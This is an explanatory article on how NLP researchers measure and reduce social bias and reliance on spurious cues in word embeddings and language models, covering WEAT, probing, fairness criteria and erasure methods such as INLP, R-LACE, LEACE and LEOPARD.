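# Social Bias and Spurious Cues in Word Embeddings and Language Models

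## Two meanings of bias and how each is measured

Language models learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use them to classify, complete or write text. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds these models, use the word "bias" for two kinds of pattern. The first is social bias, as when a model links nurses with women or handles a text differently because of the group it mentions or the person who wrote it. The second is a statistical shortcut, in which a model relies on a feature of the input that happens to accompany the right answer in the training examples, even where that link no longer holds. For example, a model trained to detect whether two sentences contradict each other may treat the word "not" as a sign that they do.

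Social bias and reliance on spurious cues both arise when a model fits regularities in text, and researchers often group them together. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) list "societal biases and spurious correlations" as a single item among the effects that training has on large language models. However, a model can score well on a measure of one and badly on a measure of the other.

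### From word vectors to prompts

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or text. A program learns it from the contexts in which the word appears. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates the idea with counts from Wikipedia. "Cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, "digital" appears near them 5 and 1,670 times, and "information" 5 and 3,325 times. Each word's counts form a vector. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Using the counts for "computer", "data" and "pie", the cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information". Later methods replace the counts with shorter learned vectors, but words that occur in similar contexts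 still have vectors that are close together.

These embeddings are static, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it refers to a rodent or a computer device. A contextual representation is a vector that a neural network computes for each occurrence of a word, based on the words around it. The best-known source of such vectors is BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

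In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) predicted people's occupations from online biographies. In one version of their system, they averaged the static embeddings of the words in each biography and passed the average to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number in the vector and uses the weights to predict a label. The vector may contain information, such as gender, that the classifier gives little or no weight, so measuring what a model encodes does not show what a prediction uses.

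*Pre-training* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes two main ways developers adapt a pretrained model to a task. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model on labelled examples of the task, which adjusts its weights to fit whatever regularities those examples contain, including accidental ones. In prompting, they write the task as text, such as a question about a job applicant, and the model continues the text with an answer, without any change to its weights. A researcher who suspects a shortcut in a fine-tuned model can search the task's training set for it. A prompted model may have no such set, in which case the cause lies somewhere in its earlier training.

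### Association, decodability and spurious cues

Representational bias is social information held in a model's representations, and it takes two forms. An association is a systematic closeness between a social group and a concept, as when "nurse" lies nearer to "woman" than to "man". Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, give the classic score for static embeddings, here for the word "doctor":

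$$\cos(v_{man}, w_{doctor}) - \cos(v_{woman}, w_{doctor})$$

A positive value means that "doctor" is closer to "man". For models like BERT, researchers often compare probabilities instead. They hide the subject of "she is a doctor", record the probability the model gives "she", and correct for the probability of "she" when the occupation is hidden too. Both measures need a reference point. Cabello and colleagues distinguish the closeness in the model from the closeness in the underlying data, which the model can exaggerate, and from an ideal in which both groups are equally close.

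Decodability, which some papers call leakage, is how easily a simple classifier can recover a protected attribute from a representation. A protected attribute is a social characteristic, such as gender or race, that should not decide how a person is treated. Suppose an applicant deletes her name and every pronoun from her CV but still lists a women's college and a netball team. A classifier can still recover her gender from a vector computed from that CV, even if the model places women no nearer to one occupation than to another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings. Because of these features, ignoring the protected attribute does not work.

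Researchers measure decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to a prediction $\hat{y}$, computing an intermediate vector $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The researcher keeps $f$ fixed and trains a probe $g$ to predict some property $z$, such as the author's gender, from $f_l(x)$. If the probe predicts $z$ well, the vectors contain information about $z$.

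A probe's accuracy needs a baseline, because probes recover a fair amount even from networks with random weights, and a powerful probe can memorise its training words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), whose check Belinkov describes, trained the same probe on random labels and subtracted that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones. Even if a probe passes this check, $f$ may not use the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still recover it. A probe that detects gender in an applicant's vector is therefore poor evidence that a hiring classifier relies on gender.

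A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. For example, someone who has only seen ducks on ponds might call any bird on a pond a duck. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a similar case by pasting photographs of water birds mostly onto water backgrounds and land birds mostly onto land backgrounds. Their example for text is negation. In crowdsourced sentence pairs, words such as "no" and "never" often appear in pairs labeled as contradictions, but a negated sentence can also follow from the other sentence, as "the man is not running" follows from "the man is asleep".

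Reliance on such a cue is a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding shortcuts automatically. The method looks for surface patterns that recur across examples but aren't logically necessary for the task, and sorts them into lexical, structural and relational patterns. Large models still rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers 124 such patterns in questions about images, and the 15 large vision-language models it tested frequently relied on them.

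### Five quantities under one name

The word "bias" is used for at least five measurable things. Intrinsic metrics are computed on the pretrained model or its vectors, before the model is used for a task, while extrinsic metrics are computed on the outputs of a system that performs a task.

| Quantity | A typical comparison | Kind of metric |
|---|---|---|
| Association of group words with concepts | Closeness of "doctor" to "man" and to "woman" | Intrinsic |
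| Decodability of an attribute | A probe's accuracy on authors' gender, against chance | Intrinsic, if the model is only pretrained |
| Treatment of texts that mention groups | A sentiment score for the same sentence with two different names | Extrinsic |
| Accuracy for different groups of authors | Error rates on posts by older and younger writers | Extrinsic |
| Loss of accuracy when a cue stops predicting the label | Accuracy on ordinary test data and on a challenge set | Extrinsic |

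The name comparison in the table uses a matched pair, which is two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership. A challenge set is test data built so that a known cue no longer predicts the label.

Cabello and colleagues insist on distinguishing the people a text describes from the people who write it. Their example is coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Several earlier papers measured fairness as the difference between a system's performance on sentences about women and its performance on sentences about men. For Cabello and colleagues, fairness would concern performance on sentences written by women and by men. The distinction is less clear for biographies because people often write their own in the third person, though De-Arteaga and colleagues note that they could not be sure of this for their data.

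Decodability is hard to classify as either intrinsic or extrinsic. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) probed representations that task training had already changed. They expected the resulting scores to track unequal performance more closely than scores from a pretrained model without task training would, but they found no correlation.

### The formulas, with one worked case

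Take an invented search tool that reads 200 biographies and returns those it labels as surgeons.

| | Surgeons | Of these, returned | Others | Of these, returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Women | 20 | 14 | 80 | 4 |

Write $Y$ for the true label (1 for surgeon), $\hat{Y}$ for the tool's label and $A$ for gender. Demographic parity requires the tool to return the same share of each group:

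$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The tool returns 50% of the men and 18% of the women, so it fails demographic parity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) presents demographic parity as a stronger version of the American "four-fifths rule" in employment, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is 36% of the men's, so the tool fails that rule too.

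Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. It permits a system to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also forbids a perfect system whenever the true label differs in frequency between the groups: a flawless tool would return 50% of the men and 20% of the women. Their alternative, equalised odds, compares people who have the same true label:

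$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$ the formula compares true-positive rates, which are 90% for male surgeons and 70% for female surgeons. For $y=0$ it compares false-positive rates, 10% and 5%. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, asks only for equal true-positive rates. The true-positive-rate gap measures how far a system falls short of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues define the gap for gender $g$ and occupation $y$ as

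$$\mathrm{Gap}_{g,y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\sim g,y}$$

where $\sim g$ is the other gender. For female surgeons it is $0.70 - 0.90 = -0.20$. Shen and colleagues drop the sign and would report 0.20.

Each occupation has its own gap, and different ways of combining the gaps measure different things. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports both the sum of the gaps across occupations and the correlation between each occupation's gap and its share of women. The sum measures how large the gaps are, while the correlation measures whether they follow existing imbalances and can be high even when every gap is small.

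Another family of criteria requires a prediction to be equally likely to be correct for each group. Of the men the tool returns, 90% are surgeons, compared with 78% of the women. Cabello and colleagues cite proofs that criteria from different families cannot all hold at once unless the true label is equally common in every group or the classifier is perfect, so a developer must otherwise choose which criteria to satisfy.

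Worst-group accuracy comes from research on spurious cues. Sagawa and colleagues form a group for every combination of a cue $a$ and a label $y$ and look at the group where the model does worst:

$$\min_{(a,y)} \; P(\hat{Y}=y \mid a, Y=y)$$

One study sorted sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a standard dataset, into six groups, based on which of three labels a pair had and whether its second sentence contained a negation. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. In these pairs, the second sentence contained a negation and followed from the first. A BERT model with ordinary training was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate on its worst group.

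The same calculation works when the cue is gender. The search tool classifies 90% of all the biographies correctly, but only 70% of those of female surgeons, its worst group. That 70% is also the true-positive rate for women, so both research traditions use the same figure here. Their measures differ for a tool that finds 70% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons. Its true-positive-rate gap is zero, but its worst-group accuracy is at most 70%.

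Hardt and colleagues concede that their criteria depend only on the joint statistics of label, prediction and attribute, so two systems that reach their decisions in quite different ways can have identical scores. Worst-group accuracy has the same limit.

### Who is harmed, and how

A formula for measuring a difference between groups does not explain why the difference is wrong. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) looked for such explanations in 146 papers on bias in NLP and found few good ones, as they report in *Language (Technology) is Power*. They sorted the papers using an existing distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or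 fails to recognise that they exist. This harm to people is different from representational bias, which is a property of vectors and might contribute to either kind of harm or to neither.

Blodgett and colleagues mainly object that papers rarely say which behaviour is harmful, "in what ways, to whom, and why". Papers treated three different findings as self-evident "racial bias": embeddings that put names associated with African Americans nearer to unpleasant words, sentiment systems that scored sentences differently according to the names in them, and toxicity detectors that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The third finding concerns the people who write the text, while the first two concern the people whose names appear in it. The papers' methods also failed to match their motives. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, often through an imagined effect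 on the screening of CVs, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat stereotyping as harmful in its own right and to state their reasoning, not necessarily to study hiring.

The survey covers only one meaning of bias and excludes papers on others, such as "hypothesis-only bias", in which a model gets the label of a sentence pair from just one of the two sentences. However, one of its categories, "questionable correlations" between a system's behaviour and language typical of particular groups, is close to the idea of a spurious cue, and 42 of the surveyed papers proposed techniques for it.

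### Four origins of predictive bias

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) was an early attempt to bring the different usages into one framework. It begins with two symptoms of bias. An outcome disparity exists when the predictions for people with attribute $A$ depart from an ideal distribution, $Q(\hat{Y} \mid A) \nsim P(Y \mid A)$. An error disparity exists when the errors are larger for some values of $A$ than for others. The ideal distribution depends on the application, so a model has predictive bias only in relation to a particular use. Shah and colleagues leave users to choose the ideal and admit that this may be hard. For example, users may have to decide whether a system should reproduce the present share of women in computer science or a more equal one.

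They trace the symptoms to four origins:

- **Label bias** enters with the people who label the training data. Annotators of hate speech, for example, made more mistakes on posts by Black authors because they did not take account of the authors' norms of speech.
- **Selection bias** means that the people behind the training data differ from the people to whom the model will apply. Developers traditionally trained grammatical software on the *Wall Street Journal*, and it works best on the language of middle-aged white men.
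- **Overamplification** happens in learning itself, even with sound labels and a representative sample. In one collection of image captions, 58% of those with a person in a kitchen mentioned women, and standard models trained on it predicted a woman 63% of the time.
- **Semantic bias** lies in the embeddings, where occupations take on the company of gendered pronouns in the source text.

The list is useful because a remedy for one origin of bias may not fix the others. A more varied sample of authors, for example, does not correct careless labels. Cabello and colleagues doubt that the list is complete. Dyslexic writers could get worse results even from a system that represents them in full proportion, because their spelling varies more. Cabello and colleagues also question whether semantic bias leads to unequal performance at all.

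Shah and colleagues connect social bias with shortcuts at the outset, when they compare it to the older problem of models that learn signals from one type of text and fail on another. But their definitions all compare people by a human attribute. Even if a model misjudges many sentences containing "not", it has no error disparity as long as it does so equally often for every group of authors.

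## Gender stereotypes in word embeddings

Research on social bias in word embeddings began with analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to x", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts the vector for "man", adds the vector for "woman" and looks for the word whose vector lies closest to the result. The answer is "queen", because the two pairs of words differ in nearly the same way:

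$$\overrightarrow{man} - \overrightarrow{woman} \approx \overrightarrow{king} - \overrightarrow{queen}$$

Vector arithmetic on word embeddings completes "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to x" with "Japan". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker". They used a public embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained with word2vec on Google News articles, many of them written by professional journalists.

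A few striking examples could be flukes, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies automatically. Starting from "she" and "he", they scored every pair of words $x$ and $y$ by how closely the difference between them ran parallel to the difference between the pronouns:

$$S(x,y) = \cos(\overrightarrow{she} - \overrightarrow{he},\; \vec{x} - \vec{y}) \quad \text{if } \lVert \vec{x} - \vec{y} \rVert \le 1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

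The limit on length keeps the two words related in meaning. Ten American crowdworkers then judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. At least half of the workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 (19%) as stereotypes, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

Occupations showed the same pattern. The words furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Occupations' positions between the two pronouns had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped they were. They also had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the positions in a second embedding, learned from web pages by a different program, GloVe, so the pattern was not limited to word2vec or to news.

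### Removing the gender direction

A single pair of words is a noisy measure of gender because words can have other meanings. "Man", for instance, is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and computed the difference vector for each. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences, and they used the unit vector $g$ in that direction to represent gender. A word's direct bias is the absolute value of its cosine with $g$. The average for 327 occupations was 0.08.

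Their main remedy, hard debiasing, has two steps once $g$ is known:

1. **Neutralise.** For every word that should be gender-neutral, such as "nurse", subtract the part of its vector that lies along $g$ and rescale the rest to length one:

$$\vec{w} \leftarrow \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

2. **Equalise.** For every pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", make the two vectors identical except along $g$, where they sit at equal distances on either side of zero. If $\mu$ is the average of the pair, $\nu$ is $\mu$ without its part along $g$, and the subscript $g$ marks the part along $g$, then each word in the pair becomes

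$$\vec{w} \leftarrow \nu + \sqrt{1 - \lVert \nu \rVert^2}\; \frac{\vec{w}_g - \mu_g}{\lVert \vec{w}_g - \mu_g \rVert}$$

After equalising, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather", though it may still be closer to both than to "gal" and "guy". Equalising erases some useful distinctions, such as the verb sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" doesn't have. A softer version of the method keeps more of the original geometry, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

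After hard debiasing, the crowdworkers judged 6% of newly generated analogies to be stereotypes, down from 19%. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to x" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. However, the analogy generator searches for word pairs whose difference is parallel to she–he, and neutralising removes almost the same direction, so the drop in stereotyped analogies is unsurprising.

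The method also depends on knowing which words to leave unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449, and treated every other word as neutral. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) found that the extended list included "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but not "godfather". They then counted how many strongly gendered analogies survived debiasing in vectors trained on Wikipedia. With the original list, 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones survived, although the method was meant to keep the former and remove the latter. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the list with a rule that neutralised a word only if it lay further along a direction drawn from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife, than along one drawn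 from pairs like man–woman. With this rule and the same projection, 94.9% of appropriate analogies and 36.7% of biased ones survived.

### The answer the program cannot give

The famous analogies have a flaw of their own. In the usual software, the answer to an analogy cannot be any of the three words in the question, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out. "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is therefore impossible, whatever the vectors contain. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the rule in an appendix, and their own scoring formula has the same effect, because a pair made of one word twice scores zero. Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow the input words and ran the best-known queries again:

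| Query | Usual code | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to x | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to x | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to x | homemaker | computer programmer |

Without the rule, the program also completes "man is to king as woman is to x" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies falls from 74% to 21%. "Doctor" in the right-hand column is therefore weak evidence that the embedding is neutral, just as "nurse" in the middle column is weak evidence that it is biased. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings encode human biases but argue that analogies are a poor way to find them.

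Researchers also choose which queries to run and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues checked the analogies in a 2019 paper on race and religion by Manzini and colleagues, and found that some of the reported words were far down the list of candidates, in one case at an average position of 212. In the first version of that paper, Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran their queries backwards and still found answers that seemed to confirm the stereotypes they expected.

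### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a more systematic measure in 2017, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect associations that people do not report. WEAT compares two sets of target words, such as mathematical and artistic terms, with two sets of attribute words, such as male and female ones. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) sets out the calculation. Each target word $c$ first receives a score for how much closer it is to the attribute set $A$ than to the attribute set $B$:

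$$s(c) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}} \cos(\vec{c}, \vec{a}) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}} \cos(\vec{c}, \vec{b})$$

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, $S$ and $T$, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{c \in S}\, s(c) - \text{mean}_{c \in T}\, s(c)}{\text{std-dev}_{c \in S \cup T}\, s(c)}$$

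Here is an invented example with two words in each target set and one in each attribute set:

| Target word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| math | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| algebra | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| poetry | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| dance | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The mathematical words average 0.08 and the artistic ones −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.084, so $d$ is 1.67. To judge significance, the researcher shuffles the target words between the two sets and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can be split between the two sets in six ways, and only the actual arrangement gives 0.14, so the p-value is one in six, though real tests use longer lists.

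*Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) recounts that Caliskan and colleagues also measured how close female names were to various occupations in a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words. The results correlated with labour market figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This comparison gives the scores an outside reference point, which analogies lack. It also means that some of what WEAT detects is a fairly accurate record of who holds which jobs. Shah and colleagues leave users to choose the ideal distribution, and so to decide whether a system should reproduce that record.

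Ethayarajh and colleagues identified two mathematical problems with WEAT. One is that word frequency can affect its scores. WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the vectors, and common words tend to have longer vectors. Even if a word co-occurs with $x$ and $y$ to exactly the same degree, its WEAT score is zero only when $x$ and $y$ are equally common. This rarely matters for "man" and "woman", but it may matter for looser sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

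The other problem is the division by the standard deviation. If every score in the invented example were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.67, so a large effect size can describe tiny differences. With one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2 (about 1.41 or −1.41 with the sample standard deviation), so only its sign carries information. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to show that "door" is significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", and significantly more female when they are "woman" and "man". Single-word sets are an extreme case, and published tests typically use about eight words per set, but the effect size ignores the scale of the scores for sets of any size.

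Their alternative, the relational inner product association, is simply the component of a word's vector along a direction defined by gendered pairs, without the division by the word's own length. For a single pair $(x, y)$ and an embedding that fits its corpus perfectly, it is proportional to

$$\log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid y)}$$

where $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability of finding $w$ near $x$. A researcher can therefore compare a word's association in the text with its association in the vectors. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text (0.119 against 0.125). For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450, and for 164 words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "king", it rose from 0.231 to 0.522. "Nurse" went from 0.190 on the female side to 1.047, although "doctor"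 became slightly less gendered.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that embeddings can give two words similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, even if they seldom appear together. This puts "Toronto" near "Melbourne", and it can also move "nurse" closer to "woman" than their direct co-occurrence warrants. This is overamplification in Shah and colleagues' sense. On average, it affected stereotyped words and words gendered by definition, but not neutral ones.

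### What debiasing left behind

Hard debiasing guarantees that "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) asked whether gender could still be recovered from the rest of the vector. They examined the debiased vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and those of gender-neutral GloVe, a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues. Gender-neutral GloVe trains new vectors and pushes gender information into the last coordinate, which the user can then discard.

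Gonen and Goldberg set aside inherently gendered words such as "mother" and labelled the others male or female by whether their original vectors were closer to "he" or "she". They clustered the 500 most male and 500 most female words with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors without using labels. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Finally, they counted the male words among the nearest neighbours of each profession.

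| Measure | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two clusters with gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of the classifier on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of a profession's original bias with its male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Three WEAT comparisons, which used male and female first names as the attribute words, also remained significant after both methods.

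The reason lies in how little one direction contributes to the similarity of two words. Split each vector into its part along $g$ and the remainder, marked $\perp$. The similarity of words $w$ and $v$ is then

$$\vec{w} \cdot \vec{v} = (\vec{w} \cdot g)(\vec{v} \cdot g) + \vec{w}_\perp \cdot \vec{v}_\perp$$

and neutralising deletes only the first product. For two occupations with the average component of 0.08, that product is 0.0064. Even if "nurse" and "receptionist" each had a component of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.59, removing the gender direction and rescaling would only lower the cosine to 0.55. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays beside "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and the neighbourhood as a whole stays apart from the one around "captain".

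Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it indirect bias. They calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball". The clusters Gonen and Goldberg found suggest that such large corrections were exceptions.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, removing the differences between the words in chosen pairs is equivalent to training on a corpus in which every other word co-occurs equally often with both members of each pair. The guarantee covers only those pairs, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may not be neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman".

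Some of the gender associations that survive debiasing are not stereotypes. The most female words in Gonen and Goldberg's clusters included "breastfeeding" and "bra", which belong together by subject matter. "Chemist" would also count as male by its neighbours if they were other scientific words that had leaned male before debiasing, even if its own vector were neutral. Gonen and Goldberg worry, however, that a program that screens CVs could learn to prefer some implicitly male words and extend the preference to their neighbours, regardless of why the words are neighbours.

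### Erasing every linear trace

The next methods dropped the assumption that researchers can name the gender direction in advance. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from labelled examples:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight vector $w$, to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which $w \cdot x = 0$. The projection is $P = I - ww^\top / (w^\top w)$, and it leaves this classifier with nothing to work on.
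3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commoner label.

Each round removes one dimension when the attribute has two values. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, labelling words by their position between "he" and "she". The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, the male and female words no longer formed separate clusters, and three WEAT comparisons were no longer statistically significant. Removing ten learned directions left the classifier with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

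INLP left some gender information in the embeddings. A small neural network, which can combine coordinates non-linearly, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

INLP trains each classifier without regard to the projection that will follow. R-LACE, which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treats the two as opponents in a game. A classifier with weights $\theta$ tries to make its loss $\ell$ on the labels $y_n$ small, while a projection $P$, which may remove only $k$ dimensions, tries to make it large:

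$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_{n} \ell\left(y_n,\; \theta^\top P x_n\right)$$

The set of allowed projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes such averages, alternating between small improvements to $\theta$ and $P$.

Removing a single dimension from the GloVe vectors reduced linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 dimensions, and removing up to ten dimensions with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues had no significant effect. But two non-linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a small neural network, still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. Most of the gender information was therefore still available to systems that apply anything more complex than a linear classifier to the vectors.

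The success of a single dimension was surprising, since the results of INLP had suggested that gender was spread over dozens. *LEACE* (2023) supplies the explanation. It proves that an attribute $Z$ is safe from linear prediction exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the attribute:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every } i$$

One direction of the proof uses the fact that the losses in question, such as logistic regression's, are convex. A linear classifier's average loss is therefore at least as high as it would be if each vector were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the classifier can do no better than ignore them. For the other direction, if the means differ, a classifier can always lower its loss by giving some weight to the difference.

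With two classes, it is enough to remove one direction, the line between the two class means. The weights of a trained classifier usually point in a different direction because they also account for correlations among the coordinates. INLP removes the classifier's direction, so the means still differ and it has to repeat the process with a new classifier.

Two groups can have equal means and still be distinguishable. Suppose that after erasure two female words sit at −2 and 2 on some axis and two male words at −1 and 1. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the axis zero weight, but a classifier that squares the coordinate can separate the words. The guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of every linear rule. A rule set by hand to label words above 1.5 as female and the rest as male would still get three of the four right.

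Many transformations equalise the means, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, as measured by average squared distance. It works in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean from each vector and apply a whitening matrix $W$, which rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the part of the result that lies in the directions correlated with the attribute.
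3. Undo the whitening of that part and subtract it from the original vector.

As a formula, with $\Sigma_{XZ}$ for the covariances between vectors and attribute, $W^+$ for the matrix that undoes the whitening, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ for the projection onto the correlated directions:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W \left(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\right)$$

LEACE requires no search, so it was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE in a test on BERT. It also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of that information behind.

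*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes mean projection, a simpler method that also meets the condition on the means by removing the direction between the two class means. On static vectors, one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP produced better WEAT scores, but most of its additional effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so the later rounds were probably not removing subtler traces of it. An improved WEAT score may therefore come from general changes to the vectors rather than from the loss of gender information.

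### Non-linear erasure

To protect an attribute against every classifier, the whole distribution of vectors, not just the mean, has to be the same for each value of the attribute. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can achieve this in general without destroying other content, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

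Later methods have come close in practice. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, kept the idea of a projection but changed its target. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection after which the male and female vectors have nearly the same distribution. It measures the distance between two distributions by comparing pairs of vectors within and across them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

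Here $x$ and $x'$ come from one group, $y$ and $y'$ come from the other, and $k$ measures similarity, which decreases with distance. If vectors are as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, the terms cancel. With the bell-shaped similarity function used here, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best version applies LEACE first, because matching distributions from limited samples tends to leave a small gap between the means.

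Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on GloVe vectors against two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which use neural networks to spread out the vectors within each gender. They then used a non-linear classifier to test whether gender could still be recovered. To measure how much meaning remained, they compared the similarity of word pairs in each embedding with human ratings.

| Vectors | Gender recovered (chance is 50%) | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
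|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 100% | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD with LEACE, 125 dimensions kept | 51.8% | 0.64 |

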